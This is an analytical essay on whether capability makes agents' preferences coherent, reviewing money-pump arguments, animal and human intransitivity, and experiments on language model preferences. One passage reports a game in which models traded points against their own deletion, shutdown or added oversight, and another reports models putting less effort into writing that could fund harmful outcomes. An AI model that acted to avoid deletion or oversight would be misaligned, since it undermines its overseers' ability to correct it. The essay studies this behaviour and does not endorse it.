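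Inconsistent choices can also cause losses when nobody is exploiting the agent. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible. He can spend $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child, or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three people. If he pays for the transplant and turns down ten such machines, 29 more people die than necessary. He has spent $1 million of a limited budget to save one life while refusing to save others for about $33,000 each. Bales acknowledges that ordinary events can cause such losses, but says this justifies immunity to them only in situations the agent is likely to meet.

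The value of such immunity depends on how often an agent would otherwise be exploited. Suppose the shopper goes to the market 300 times a year, and on one visit in a hundred she meets a dealer who takes her once round the circle. She loses nine pennies a year, which hardly justifies spending an afternoon sorting out her preferences. A trading program with the same flaw that met such a dealer in 1% of a million daily trades would lose £300 a day, and its owners would want to fix it.

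People seem to be more like the shopper. In 2016 the psychologists Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig reviewed research on incoherent choices and found little evidence that they do people much harm in practice. This may be partly because few studies have looked for harm. But the standard examples also leave out a simple defence, which is that someone who notices she is paying for the same apple again can walk away.

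Checking for consistency also takes a lot of computation. An agent whose options differ in 20 yes-or-no features has more than a million options and about 550 billion pairs to compare. It could score the options with a simple formula instead, but the formula might ignore how the features interact. An agent can make expected utility easier to calculate by describing the world more coarsely, as Bales notes, but then it misses details. It could also have used the effort it put into consistency to learn enough about the stock market to avoid being exploited there.

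Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence is usually impractical, but suggests that people wouldn't notice any inconsistency too subtle for a powerful AI to find in itself. This is plausible for mistakes that the AI tries to avoid and can detect more easily than people can. The argument doesn't cover inconsistencies that an AI could remove but has no reason to, which people might notice easily.

### Why would an incoherent agent reform?

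The shopper lost three pennies, but she considered each of the three swaps an improvement. Katja Grace, who wrote most of the AI Impacts page, asks why, from the shopper's own point of view, the lost pennies should be a reason to change her preferences, rather than a price she is glad to have paid for three improvements.

Grace thinks an inconsistency in someone's preferences can spread to her other valuations. Suppose she is indifferent between an apple and €1, and also between an apple and €2. By trading through apples, she can go from €2 to €1 without making a swap she minds. If a loaf of bread is worth €2 to her, it is worth one apple and also two apples. Almost any valuation might follow from hers, much as anything follows from a contradiction in logic. She can therefore find equally good grounds for becoming more or less coherent. Grace observes that people seem to become more coherent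 over time, and asks for an explanation that would also apply to unfamiliar minds.

The shopper has a reason to avoid the whole series of swaps, which answers part of the puzzle. She would start with an apple and ten pennies and end with an apple and seven, and she prefers the ten. Although she prefers the result of each swap to what she had before, she can't conclude that the final position is better than the first, because her preferences aren't transitive.

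That isn't yet a reason to change what she likes. She still prefers a quince to an apple, and giving up that preference would be a loss by her present standards. Bales makes a similar point about an AI that has circular preferences, including a preference for C over A, and designs a successor that consistently ranks A above C. The successor will spend resources to get A when it could have had C, which the original AI considers worse than useless. An agent like this might prefer to keep its circular preferences and watch out for dealers.

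According to AI Impacts, the prospect of loss would lead an agent to change itself only under certain conditions. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, the likely loss must be large enough to deserve attention, and the agent must see that loss as a reason to become more coherent. It must also be able to alter its own preferences. Any of these conditions could fail. For example, a short-sighted agent gets something it wants at every swap and may never compare where it started with where it ended.

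Outside pressure doesn't depend on the agent's point of view. A shopper who runs out of pennies can't buy more fruit, and developers can retrain a program that wastes their money. Such pressure is probably the better explanation of why capable agents would tend to lose their costly inconsistencies. But developers mainly want the program to serve their own aims. They wouldn't be content with a program that consistently preferred quinces if their customers wanted apples, and they might leave an inconsistency alone if it cost them nothing.

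### Pressure against particular losses

The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion than its supporters wanted. Bales thinks the risk of exploitation will push advanced AI somewhat closer to maximizing expected utility, especially in situations it often meets or where someone is likely to take advantage of it. Even this may be slightly too strong, because an agent can often prevent a loss without coming any closer to having a utility function. The shopper could settle on a ranking of the three fruits, refuse to buy back anything she has just sold, or stop talking to the dealer. All three would save her pennies, but only the ranking would make her preferences transitive.

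The pressure to choose consistently should be strongest when an agent constantly spends a resource that has many uses. A company that pays for expensive time savings in one department and refuses cheap ones in another could save more time for the same money by shifting some of its budget to the second, and it will probably notice. Someone who has never decided whether she would rather be a nurse or a violinist may make that choice only once in her life, and she can leave the preference unsettled as long as she doesn't give up a bonus for nothing.

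## Capability and consistency in animals, people and groups

If capability makes agents consistent, cleverer animals should make contradictory choices less often than simpler ones, and people should make fewer as they grow up and learn more. The hot mess theory predicts the opposite. Sohl-Dickstein's survey relied on impressions of species and organisations, but biologists, psychologists and economists have recorded choices and counted the contradictions.

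### Bees, worms, flies and fish

In *Intransitivity of preferences in honey bees*, Shafir (1994) gave 15 bees choices between pairs of artificial flowers that differed in depth and amount of sugar water. Animals rarely choose the same way every time, so biologists usually count an option as preferred if the animal picks it more than half the time. By this standard, three bees preferred flower A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A. The other 12 chose consistently with a fixed value for each flower.

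These circular preferences suggest that bees compare flowers one feature at a time. Suppose flower A is the deepest and holds the most sugar water, and B, C and D are each slightly shallower and hold slightly less than the one before. A bee that ignores small differences in depth will prefer A to B, B to C and C to D, because the first flower in each pair holds more sugar water. But A is so much deeper than D that the bee can't ignore the difference, so it prefers D to A.

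Much simpler animals can have circular preferences too. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that *C. elegans* worms, which have only 302 neurons, preferred one odour to a second and the second to a third, but the third to the first. The researchers adjusted the doses until they found a combination that reliably produced this circle, so the result doesn't show how often worms have circular preferences in ordinary life.

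Fruit flies seem more consistent. In *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017) let males choose between females from ten inbred lines, testing each of the 45 possible pairings at least ten times. Random choices would produce a circle (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A) in about 30 of the 120 possible groups of three lines, but the males produced at most about six. The males also tended to mate with the females that had the most offspring, though this result excludes one line that was fertile but unpopular.

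Part of this order arose because some female lines mated more readily than others. When the researchers corrected for this, the share of groups without a circle fell from 95% to 88%.

Each male also chose only once, so the result describes the flies as a group, and a group can look far more consistent than its members. If every male picked the better of two lines only 70% of the time, one male choosing between each pair of three lines would make circular choices 21% of the time, barely better than the 25% expected from tossing coins. The majority choices of 15 males would be circular only about 5% of the time. Arbuthnott and colleagues point out that two unrelated strains of males made similar choices, which suggests that individual males share a ranking, though they might still follow it unreliably.

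*Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive* avoids this problem by testing each fish on every pair of options. The researchers showed each of 40 females three males, two at a time, and recorded which male she spent more time near. The choices of 36 females were consistent with a ranking of the three males, compared with the 30 expected by chance.

These results are a poor basis for comparing species. They would rank flies above fish and fish above bees in consistency, but the fish had three options, the bees four and the flies ten. Some options were also harder to rank than others, and the researchers who tested worms were looking for circular preferences. There is no common scale for the capability of a bee and a cichlid, and with so few species, one unusual species could reverse any trend. The experiments do show that circular preferences don't require much intelligence.

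Consistency can also change within one animal. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* reports that monkeys chose between foods more consistently when they were hungry. Eating doesn't make a monkey less intelligent, so a low consistency score may only mean that the monkey doesn't much care which food it gets.

### Ant colonies and slime moulds

Another kind of test adds a *decoy*, an inferior option that the agent has little reason to choose. If a diner prefers soup to salad, learning that the restaurant also serves stale bread shouldn't make her prefer the salad. Economists call this requirement the independence of irrelevant alternatives. An agent that picks the highest option in a fixed ranking satisfies it.

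The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell without a brain, but it can search for food by spreading towards it. Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman offered it a choice between a 3% oatmeal mixture in the dark and a 5% mixture under bright light, which harms it. Yong reports in *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans* that the moulds chose each food equally often. When the researchers added a 1% mixture in the dark, few moulds chose it, but about 80% now chose the 3% mixture and only about 20% the 5% one. This large shift suggests that the poor food made the other food in the dark more attractive, although a mould with no preference between the 3% and 5% mixtures could choose either without violating a ranking.

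In *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, Sasaki and Pratt (2011) tested how a decoy affects nest preference in *Temnothorax* ants, which choose a new nest as a colony. Ants tested alone switched their preference between two nest sites after they encountered an unattractive third site, the decoy, but whole colonies did not.

This may be because the ants in a colony don't need to compare nests. If an ant never compares them, a bad third nest can't make another nest look better to it. *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* describes a simple model in which each ant inspects a nest and either accepts it and recruits others, or rejects it and keeps searching. The model reproduces the choices that colonies make.

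In this experiment, ant colonies were more consistent than individual ants, apparently because the members' errors didn't accumulate. This is a good counterexample to the argument that complex systems are less coherent because they have more parts that can go wrong, since a colony has many more parts than an ant.

Working as a group doesn't guarantee consistency, though. The slime mould also decides collectively, in a sense, because each part of the cell responds to its surroundings and to neighbouring parts. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* examines groups in which support for an option attracts more support, as when ants follow a trail that other ants have strengthened. How strong this feedback should be depends on the number of options, so adding an option may change the group's preference. Whether a group is more consistent than its members depends on how they influence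 one another.

### Age, schooling and wealth

Comparisons among people avoid some of the problems with comparing species, because everyone can do the same task. In *GARP for Kids*, Harbaugh, Krause and Berry (2001) asked children and undergraduates to choose among bundles of crisps and fruit juice, then checked the choices against the generalized axiom of revealed preference, the test that the coffee and tea shopper failed. Seven-year-olds violated the axiom much more often than eleven-year-olds, who did about as well as the undergraduates. Undergraduates can do many things that eleven-year-olds can't, so consistency in this task seems to level off long before capability does.

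In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues tested more than 1,000 Dutch adults. Each person made 25 decisions about how to divide money between two accounts, knowing that only one would pay out and that each had an equal chance. The average score on the CCEI, where 1 means full consistency, was about 0.88. People with more education tended to score higher. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more household wealth.

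These are correlations, so they don't show that consistency makes people wealthier. Consistent people might waste less money, but people with money to manage might also get more practice at such decisions. The link with wealth remained after the researchers controlled for many other differences between households, which makes some alternative explanations less likely.

An experiment in Malawi gives better evidence about schooling. *The role of education interventions in improving economic rationality* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2018) examined a programme that gave randomly selected girls a year of financial support for secondary school. The support reduced absence and dropout. Four years later, the girls who had received it chose more consistently than those who had not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for changes in cognitive skills. Schooling apparently taught the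 girls something about making decisions that tests of cognitive skill didn't measure.

Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the relative independence of thinking biases and cognitive ability*, found across seven studies that many well-known biases had almost no relation to cognitive ability. One was the preference for certainty that leads people to violate the independence axiom in Allais's problem. Another was framing, in which people respond differently to the same facts when they are worded differently. For example, they may approve of a medical programme that saves 200 of 600 patients but reject one that lets 400 of the 600 die.

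Participants with higher cognitive ability were less likely to make some other mistakes. For example, if a light is red 70% of the time, the best strategy is to guess red every time, but many people guess red only about 70% of the time.

The design of framing studies may explain part of the contrast. Usually one group reads the first description and another group reads the second. An intelligent participant who saw both might easily notice that they are equivalent, but she has no reason to invent the version she wasn't shown. This fits one of AI Impacts' conditions for reform, that an agent must be able to detect its inconsistency before it can remove it.

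The human evidence suggests a modest positive link between capability and consistent choice, at least when people make simple choices about money or snacks. Childhood development and schooling both seem to increase consistency. But the link is weak enough that a very able person may contradict herself about as often as anyone else when nothing draws her attention to the contradictions.

### A rule that makes circles and improves accuracy

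Inconsistent choices can also come from a rule that works well. Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016), in *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, propose that people compare options one attribute at a time and give less weight to whichever option is worse on that attribute. They call this *selective integration*, and it resembles the way the bees seem to compare flowers.

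The rule can explain the traveller's circular preferences among Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam. Suppose she scores each city for cheap fares, museums and weather, with the scores taken from an example by Tsetsos and colleagues.

| | Cardiff | Bangkok | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap fare | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Museums | 15 | 10 | 20 |
| Weather | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Total | 45 | 45 | 45 |

The cities are equally good overall. Suppose she uses the most extreme version of the rule, which ignores the losing score on each attribute. When she compares Cardiff with Bangkok, Cardiff wins on fare and museums and gets 20 + 15 = 35. Bangkok wins only on weather and gets 20, so she chooses Cardiff. By the same calculation, Bangkok beats Amsterdam by 35 to 20, and Amsterdam beats Cardiff by 35 to 20.

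Tsetsos and colleagues tested this on 21 people, who chose between pairs of job candidates. The heights of three bars showed each candidate's intelligence, motivation and experience, and participants had to choose the candidate whose bars were higher on average. Three of the candidates had scores that followed the same pattern as the cities. Most participants compared each pair of these three 162 times. Eleven people's choices formed a statistically significant circle, which ran in the predicted direction for ten of them.

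A person could produce such a circle by switching between consistent rankings. If she ranked the candidates A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A another third, and C, A, B the rest, she would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each. Each ranking can agree with at most two of these three choices, so the three percentages can't add up to more than 200% however she mixes her rankings. One participant chose A over B 80% of the time, B over C 81% and C over A 82%, a total of 243%. Only three of the 21 people exceeded the limit by a statistically significant amount. Tsetsos and colleagues consider this test too strict for their experiment, because ordinary errors can hide a real circle. They also doubt that anyone judging the heights of bars would have a reason to keep changing rankings.

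Ignoring some information can make a person's choices more accurate because the brain's processing is noisy, and some of the noise arises late, while the person is adding up the evidence. Suppose Cardiff's museum score rises to 20, which makes it the best city by 50 to 45 when all the scores are added up. If the traveller ignores the losing scores, Cardiff leads by 40 to 20. A random disturbance of 10 points in Bangkok's favour would reverse the first result but not the second.

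The rule can pick the worse city. If Bangkok's weather score rises to 25 instead, Bangkok becomes the best city by 50 to 45, but the rule still favours Cardiff by 35 to 25. The participants showed a milder form of this error. They were less accurate when the better candidate lost on most attributes, although they still chose correctly more often than not. This suggests that people give losing scores less weight but don't ignore them completely.

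Tsetsos and colleagues simulated many such choices to find out when discounting the losing scores improves accuracy. Without late noise, the most accurate policy was to count all scores equally. As late noise increased, the most accurate policy discounted the losing scores more heavily. The researchers also estimated late noise and discounting for the 93 people in their four experiments, and found that people with more late noise discounted more. Fitting might itself have created this correlation, because both estimates came from fitting one model to the same choices. They checked this with simulated choices and found almost no correlation.

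In this task, the rule that produces circular preferences can also make an agent more capable. Circular preferences do the traveller no harm as long as the three cities are equally good and switching is free. But the rule's benefit depends on noise that she can't remove. Tsetsos and colleagues accept that strengthening all the scores equally could work even better, but argue that the brain's limited energy prevents this. An agent without that limit could add up all the scores accurately and avoid circular preferences.

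### When the best choice depends on what comes next

An animal can also choose A over B, B over C and C over A without any noise in its choices. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014) models an animal that maximises its food energy per unit of time. According to the University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, the model assumes that the foods available now are a guide to those available soon, and that at least one food takes a different amount of time to handle from the others.

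A simpler case with invented numbers shows how this can produce a circle. A bird finds two foods but can eat only one before other animals take the other. It will find nothing else that day.

| Food | Energy | Minutes to eat | Minutes before another animal takes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grub | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Nut | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Crust | 8 | 5 | 1 |

If the bird finds the grub and the nut, it should start with the grub. It finishes in two minutes, when the nut is still there, and gets 14 units of energy from the two. If it started with the nut, it would lose the grub and get only 10. If it finds the nut and the crust, it has time for only one and should take the nut. If it finds the crust and the grub, it again has time for only one and should take the crust. The bird therefore chooses the grub over the nut, the nut over the crust, and the crust over the grub. Any other choice would leave it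 with less energy.

The economist Herbert Gintis was unimpressed by the original model. He told Nature News, in *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014), that the choices only seem to violate transitivity because there are really more than three options. In the bird's case he is clearly right. Eating the grub with the nut to follow is a different outcome from eating the grub alone, and once we separate them, the bird's choices fit one ranking:

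grub, then nut (14) > nut (10) > crust (8) > grub alone (4)

This redescription is legitimate even by Broome's strict standard, because ten extra units of energy are a good reason to prefer one outcome to another. It also predicts that the bird would choose the nut over the grub if another animal were going to take the nut within one minute. Latty told Nature News that researchers could run a similar experiment by training animals to search for foods with different chances of disappearing and reappearing. She thinks some animals look irrational in the laboratory because they evolved to decide whether to eat one item or keep looking, whereas researchers show them several items at once.

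The description may also need to include the animal's own condition. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* studied how a decoy affected starlings' choices. The birds had to learn about their options by trying them, which could leave them hungrier in one part of the experiment than in another. The decoy seemed to change their preferences only when their hunger differed in this way, and wanting different things when hungry is not inconsistent.

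An option can affect which choice is best for an animal even if the animal never takes that option. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* discusses a model of a predator choosing which herd to attack, in which the best choice can depend on a herd that the predator would never attack. The slime mould's response to the weak oatmeal might be explained in a similar way, since poor food nearby could indicate what else is around. But without evidence about the places where slime moulds live, this explanation is just a story that makes the behaviour look sensible.

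Huneman and Martens (2017) argue in *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours* that when natural selection seems to favour inconsistent behaviour, the behaviour is often consistent once the options are properly described. They distinguish these cases from those in which selection produces inconsistency indirectly, for instance when an animal uses a decision rule that evolved for other circumstances.

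The traveller's circular choices among the three cities are hard to explain away by describing the options differently. Cardiff offers her the same fare, museums and weather whether she chooses it over Bangkok or Amsterdam, and rejecting a city doesn't affect whether she can visit it later. The bird's particular choices get it more food, so it would lose energy if it followed a fixed ranking of the three foods. The traveller benefits only from the rule behind her choices, which helps her when one city really is better. If she could keep the rule's accuracy in those cases and break ties in a fixed order, she would lose nothing by becoming consistent.

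## Capability and consistency in language models' preferences

Language models are easier to compare than bees and fish because researchers can ask every model the same thousands of questions and compare the answers with the models' scores on ability tests. Researchers have still reached conflicting conclusions about whether more capable models have more consistent preferences.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made the best-known case that more capable language models have more consistent preferences. They used 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The models could answer only "A" or "B".

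The researchers asked about each pair several times, in both orders, and recorded how often a model picked each event. They then looked for utilities that would explain these percentages. In the statistical model they used, the utility of an event varies around an average, so a language model can rank one event above another and still sometimes pick the lower one. The probability of picking *x* over *y* is

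P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is an event's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ converts the fraction into a probability using the normal distribution. Suppose a parrot has an average utility of 2 and a kayak has 1, each with a variance of ½. The fraction is then 1, and Φ(1) is about 0.84, so the model should pick the parrot about 84% of the time. If one set of utilities fits all the percentages, the model's preferences are choice-consistent apart from noise.

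Models with higher MMLU scores had stronger preferences and fewer cycles. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% that random choices would produce. Mazeika's team concluded that language models have values "in a meaningful sense", and that these values become more coherent as models get larger.

Part of this trend may be an improvement in repeat consistency. Occasional answers that depart from a model's ranking can produce cycles even when the ranking never changes, so a large model could produce fewer cycles than a small one with an equally consistent ranking if it made fewer of these errors.

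### Choosing a task and then doing it

The models' answers in this experiment had no consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead required 20 models to carry out the tasks they chose. One set of tasks consisted mainly of real questions from the website Quora. The other came from GDPval, a collection of professional tasks from 44 occupations. To save money, the researchers cut off the professional work after a few hundred words, but the models didn't know this when they chose.

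The models had clear and often similar preferences. They liked explaining concepts and avoided product recommendations, ethical judgements and questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Nearly all of them most liked questions designed to elicit the kind of essay models write when they can write anything. When offered a short and a long version of a task, they usually chose the short one more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models.

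On the Quora questions, more capable models also had fewer cycles. The correlation between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate was −0.67, where −1 would be a perfect downward trend and 0 no trend. But some models had a strong position bias, meaning they tended to pick an option because it came first or second. The most extreme, Llama 3.3 70B, favoured whichever professional task came first by odds of about 257 to 1. When Wang's team removed the models with strong position bias, the correlation on Quora weakened slightly to −0.60. On the professional tasks it was only −0.25, which is statistically indistinguishable from no trend.

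Wang and colleagues prefer the results that include every model, because a cycle is incoherent whether it comes from position bias or from conflicting values. That is reasonable for predicting what a model will do, but less helpful for finding out whether capable models have better-ordered values, since the choices of a model that nearly always picks the first task are weak evidence of which tasks it likes.

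The weak correlation isn't good evidence against a trend either. It comes from only 13 models, and five of the seven that the researchers removed were among the eight least capable. Removing them narrowed the range of capability, which makes any trend harder to detect.

### Making one option better

Ajayi and colleagues set a harder test in June 2026. They took 100 of the original 500 or so events and wrote three worse and three better versions of each, which they called a ladder. In one ladder, the original event is that a human is happy for ten minutes. The lowest step is a faint flicker of contentment, and the highest is happiness more intense than anything the person has felt before.

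They then compared every step of each ladder with 30 unrelated events, asking each question 20 times. Each step up a ladder improves the option, so a model should pick it at least as often as it picked the step below. If the model ever picks it less often, it fails for that ladder and that unrelated event. For example, when GLM-4.5 Hybrid had to choose between human happiness and saving one alligator from death, it chose happiness less often at two of the six steps up the ladder, including the last.

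On average, the 16 model versions passed 59.5% of the time. The table gives the pass rates for the three sizes of GPT-5.4, with and without reasoning before the answer.

| Model, from smallest to largest | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped at every size, and the smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it. The middle model did best both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model than any of these, scored 60.0% without reasoning. Reasoning also helped two of the three other models tested both ways, but it lowered the score of GLM-4.5 Hybrid from 79.5% to 70.7%.

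Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't seem to result from capability. Their evidence against size as the cause is stronger than their evidence against capability, because reasoning makes models better at many tasks and usually raised their consistency scores too. But capability alone can't explain why the largest GPT-5.4 was less consistent than the less capable Mini version when both could reason.

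When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time. They made mistakes when they had to compare each step separately with something else, such as an alligator. Framing may mislead people in a similar way, when they see only one of two equivalent descriptions.

Ajayi and colleagues also noticed that models failed more often on religion and personal freedom than on the survival of people and animals. They suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training data. This is plausible, but the final set contained only one ladder about religion and three about personal freedom, so the difference could easily come from a few badly written steps.

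### From preferences to effort

People often work harder for outcomes they strongly prefer. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do the same. They first asked seven models to choose between policies, and between saving lives in different countries, religious groups and animal species. The utilities they fitted to these choices predicted 94.4% of further choices.

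The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The instructions described each task as a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. A panel of three language models compared the two pieces of writing without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

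The writing that could win a preferred outcome was better in 51.2% of the comparisons that were not ties, which is statistically indistinguishable from half. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Promising outcomes further apart in the ranking made no difference, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote their essays. Even the promise of saving 1,000 human lives didn't make the writing better than no promise.

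The models could have written better. When the instructions stressed the importance of doing well, their writing won 76.8% of the comparisons and improved reliably in 25 of the 28 combinations. The promised outcomes also had some effect. When winning would fund something harmful, the models' writing won only 40.5% of comparisons with writing for which the sponsor had promised nothing.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a consistent ranking is not evidence that a model's preferences motivate it. This seems right as far as the quality of the model's writing is concerned. However, the models may not have believed the sponsor was real, or training may have taught them to put in as much effort as the instructions ask for, whatever the reward. A salaried translator might take equal care over leaflets for two charities despite much preferring one of the charities.

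Preferences may also affect other kinds of behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) looked for trade-offs instead. Eight models played a game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 points, with instructions to get as many points as possible. Choosing 3 carried a penalty, such as deletion, shutdown or more human oversight, with a severity between 0 and 10. In another version, choosing 2 earned the model free time. A model with preferences about both points and the penalty should have chosen 3 less often as the penalty became more severe.

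Each model faced six kinds of consequence, which made 48 combinations of model and consequence. Mikaelson and colleagues found meaningful coherence in only five, three of which involved deletion. In 26, the models made no detectable trade-off. Capability didn't have a simple effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to more kinds of consequence than Gemini 1.5 Pro, but GPT-5 responded to fewer than the older GPT-4o.

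Some of these failures are not inconsistencies. Gemini 1.5 Pro never noticeably changed its choices in any version of the game. Choosing 3 every time is consistent for a model that prefers only points, or that follows the instruction to maximise them. The test is meant to identify models that trade points off against their own deletion, oversight or free time, but a model can have consistent preferences without giving weight to any of these.

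### Why the tests disagree

The results conflict less than the conclusions do, because each experiment tests something different. A model can avoid cycles if it has a ranking of the options and follows it reliably. For the utilities to predict new choices, the ranking must also extend to pairs the model hasn't seen, though a few mistakes do little harm. To pass the ladder test, the ranking must respond correctly to every improvement. The writing experiment tests whether a preference between outcomes changes how hard a model works to bring one about.

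The same answers can pass one test and fail another. Ajayi and colleagues tested whether an option's position on its ladder helped predict held-out choices. It did in about 95% of cases, even though roughly 40% of the comparisons contained at least one step where an improvement made the option less popular. Predictions can be good as long as better options usually win, but the ladder test allows no exceptions.

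It is also a severe test because each comparison has six steps. If each step failed independently one time in twelve, only about 59% of comparisons would pass. Many of these failures are not preference cycles, which require the percentage to cross 50% in the wrong direction. If a model picks happiness over the alligator 95% of the time at one step and 90% at the next, it fails the test even though it prefers happiness both times.

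Position bias affects the tests in different ways. If a model always picked the first option, Mazeika and colleagues would average its answers over both orders and conclude that it had no preference between any two events. Wang and colleagues put each pair in a random order and didn't correct for position when they counted cycles, so they would find cycles in about 25% of triples. In the ladder test, the model would pick each step exactly half the time and get a perfect score, because that percentage never falls.

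Any model that ignores the improvements will pass the ladder test in the same way. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1% with reasoning, but on average it chose the higher steps only slightly more often than the lower ones. This may be sensible, since someone could consider an alligator's life more important than ten minutes of happiness of any intensity. But in that case, passing is weak evidence that the model values improvements consistently. Opus 4.6 also wrote most of the steps, which might have given it an advantage.

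In the points game, the option with a drawback was always the number 3, so a fixed preference for that number would look the same as a desire for points. Zhou and Ackerman had their judges compare each pair of texts in both orders, so position bias is unlikely to explain why the promised outcomes had no effect.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that position bias does not always cause cycles. They asked 12 models to choose between investments that differed only in expected return and risk. Eleven of the models avoided cycles in more than 95% of triples. But when two investments were identical, most models strongly favoured one position, which costs an investor nothing. Position bias is more likely to cause cycles when the options are hard to compare, and Wang and colleagues think the long descriptions of the professional tasks may have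 made the bias worse.

The same experiment tested the models with a decoy, a third investment that was clearly worse than one of the original two. The decoy often changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original two, but seldom changed which one it preferred. In the Qwen 3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o families, the decoy affected the larger model more than the smaller one. A study that counted only cycles would miss this inconsistency.

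Random variation matters most in tests that don't allow a percentage to fall. Suppose a model always prefers the ladder option but has an independent 1% chance of slipping on each answer. With 20 answers at each of the seven levels, it would pass only about 31% of the time. Ajayi and colleagues limited this variation by using a setting that makes a model nearly always give its most probable answer, but this also meant that the 20 answers contained much less information than 20 independent ones.

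Mikaelson and colleagues asked each question 50 times at each of 11 levels of severity. They generally counted a response as meaningful only if the share of choices going to one option moved in one direction across the whole range. When GPT-4o faced restrictions on its capabilities, this share changed by 90 percentage points over the range, but not steadily, so they classified the response as a weak trade-off. Some of their 17 weak trade-offs may be consistent preferences with a little noise. Wang's cycle counts also include noise, because that study used a setting that allows more variation in the answers.

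Wording is harder to separate from preference. Wang and colleagues found that models preferred well-written questions, so part of an apparent preference for a subject could be a preference for how the question was written. On the ladders, the middle step keeps its original short wording, such as "A human is happy for ten minutes", while the steps around it are longer and more detailed. One of the two falls in the alligator example came at this step, so GLM-4.5 Hybrid may have been responding to the style of the description rather than the amount of happiness.

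Instructions can also affect the results. A model that must answer "A" or "B" can't answer that it has no preference, so a gap in its preferences may look like a ranking. When Ajayi and colleagues allowed the models to reason, they also told them to take their time, so part of the gains may come from that instruction. In the writing experiment, a few sentences about the importance of doing well had far more effect than any outcome the models preferred.

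### What improves with capability

More capable models seem to have fewer cycles when they choose between pairs of options. Mazeika's team and Wang's team found this with different models and different kinds of choice, and the trend on the Quora questions remained when Wang's team used six other measures of capability. Some of the improvement probably comes from fewer slips and less position bias. Models that reason before answering had much less position bias on average, which may also be why reasoning helped most models on the ladders. These gains in reliability don't require a model to acquire new values or organise its values better.

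There is little sign that capability alone makes a model's preferences respond correctly to every improvement, and none of these experiments shows that capability makes preferences affect effort. The newest models that Wang's and Ajayi's teams tested for consistency were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Developers have since released more capable models, which may do better.

Training can make a model more consistent without making it larger. Buchanan and Foster trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to follow a simple formula for weighing return against risk, one almost indifferent to risk and the other more cautious. Both learned to treat identical investments almost equally wherever they appeared, and closely matched their intended attitudes to risk on choices they hadn't seen in training. The copy that was almost indifferent to risk also became less sensitive to decoys, but the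 cautious copy became more sensitive to them.

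## Persistence: keeping to a goal through a long task

The strongest reason to think that capability requires coherence comes from long tasks. Much of the work people want from a capable agent takes days, not the moment needed to choose between two options.

Suppose a programmer is investigating why an online shop sometimes charges customers twice. On Monday she learns how to reproduce the fault, on Tuesday she rules out the database, and on Wednesday she fixes a timing error and finds a second one that the first had hidden. The second error makes sense to her only because she remembers what she has already tried. If she spent Wednesday redesigning the login page instead, she could do every step brilliantly and still never fix the fault.

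Many difficult tasks have steps that depend on one another, so an agent can finish them only if its later steps serve the same aim as its earlier ones. A highly capable agent can finish many such tasks, so it must be persistent. Unlike the money pump arguments, this one doesn't depend on anyone exploiting the agent, because an agent that keeps changing course will fail anyway. The argument also applies to unfamiliar problems, which people usually solve by linking many familiar steps. An agent without persistence might answer millions of short questions and still be unable to link steps in this way.

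The conclusion is partly true by definition, since capability includes the ability to do difficult tasks, and many of those are long. But the definition doesn't specify how steady the agent must be during a task, or whether it needs any goal beyond that task.

### Avoiding mistakes and correcting them

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time sounds reliable. But if a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, the arithmetic is the same as for the hundred-part system, and the agent succeeds only 37% of the time:

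0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Now suppose the agent checks each step, and the checks catch and repair nine errors in ten. Only one step in a thousand still goes wrong, and the agent succeeds 90% of the time:

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

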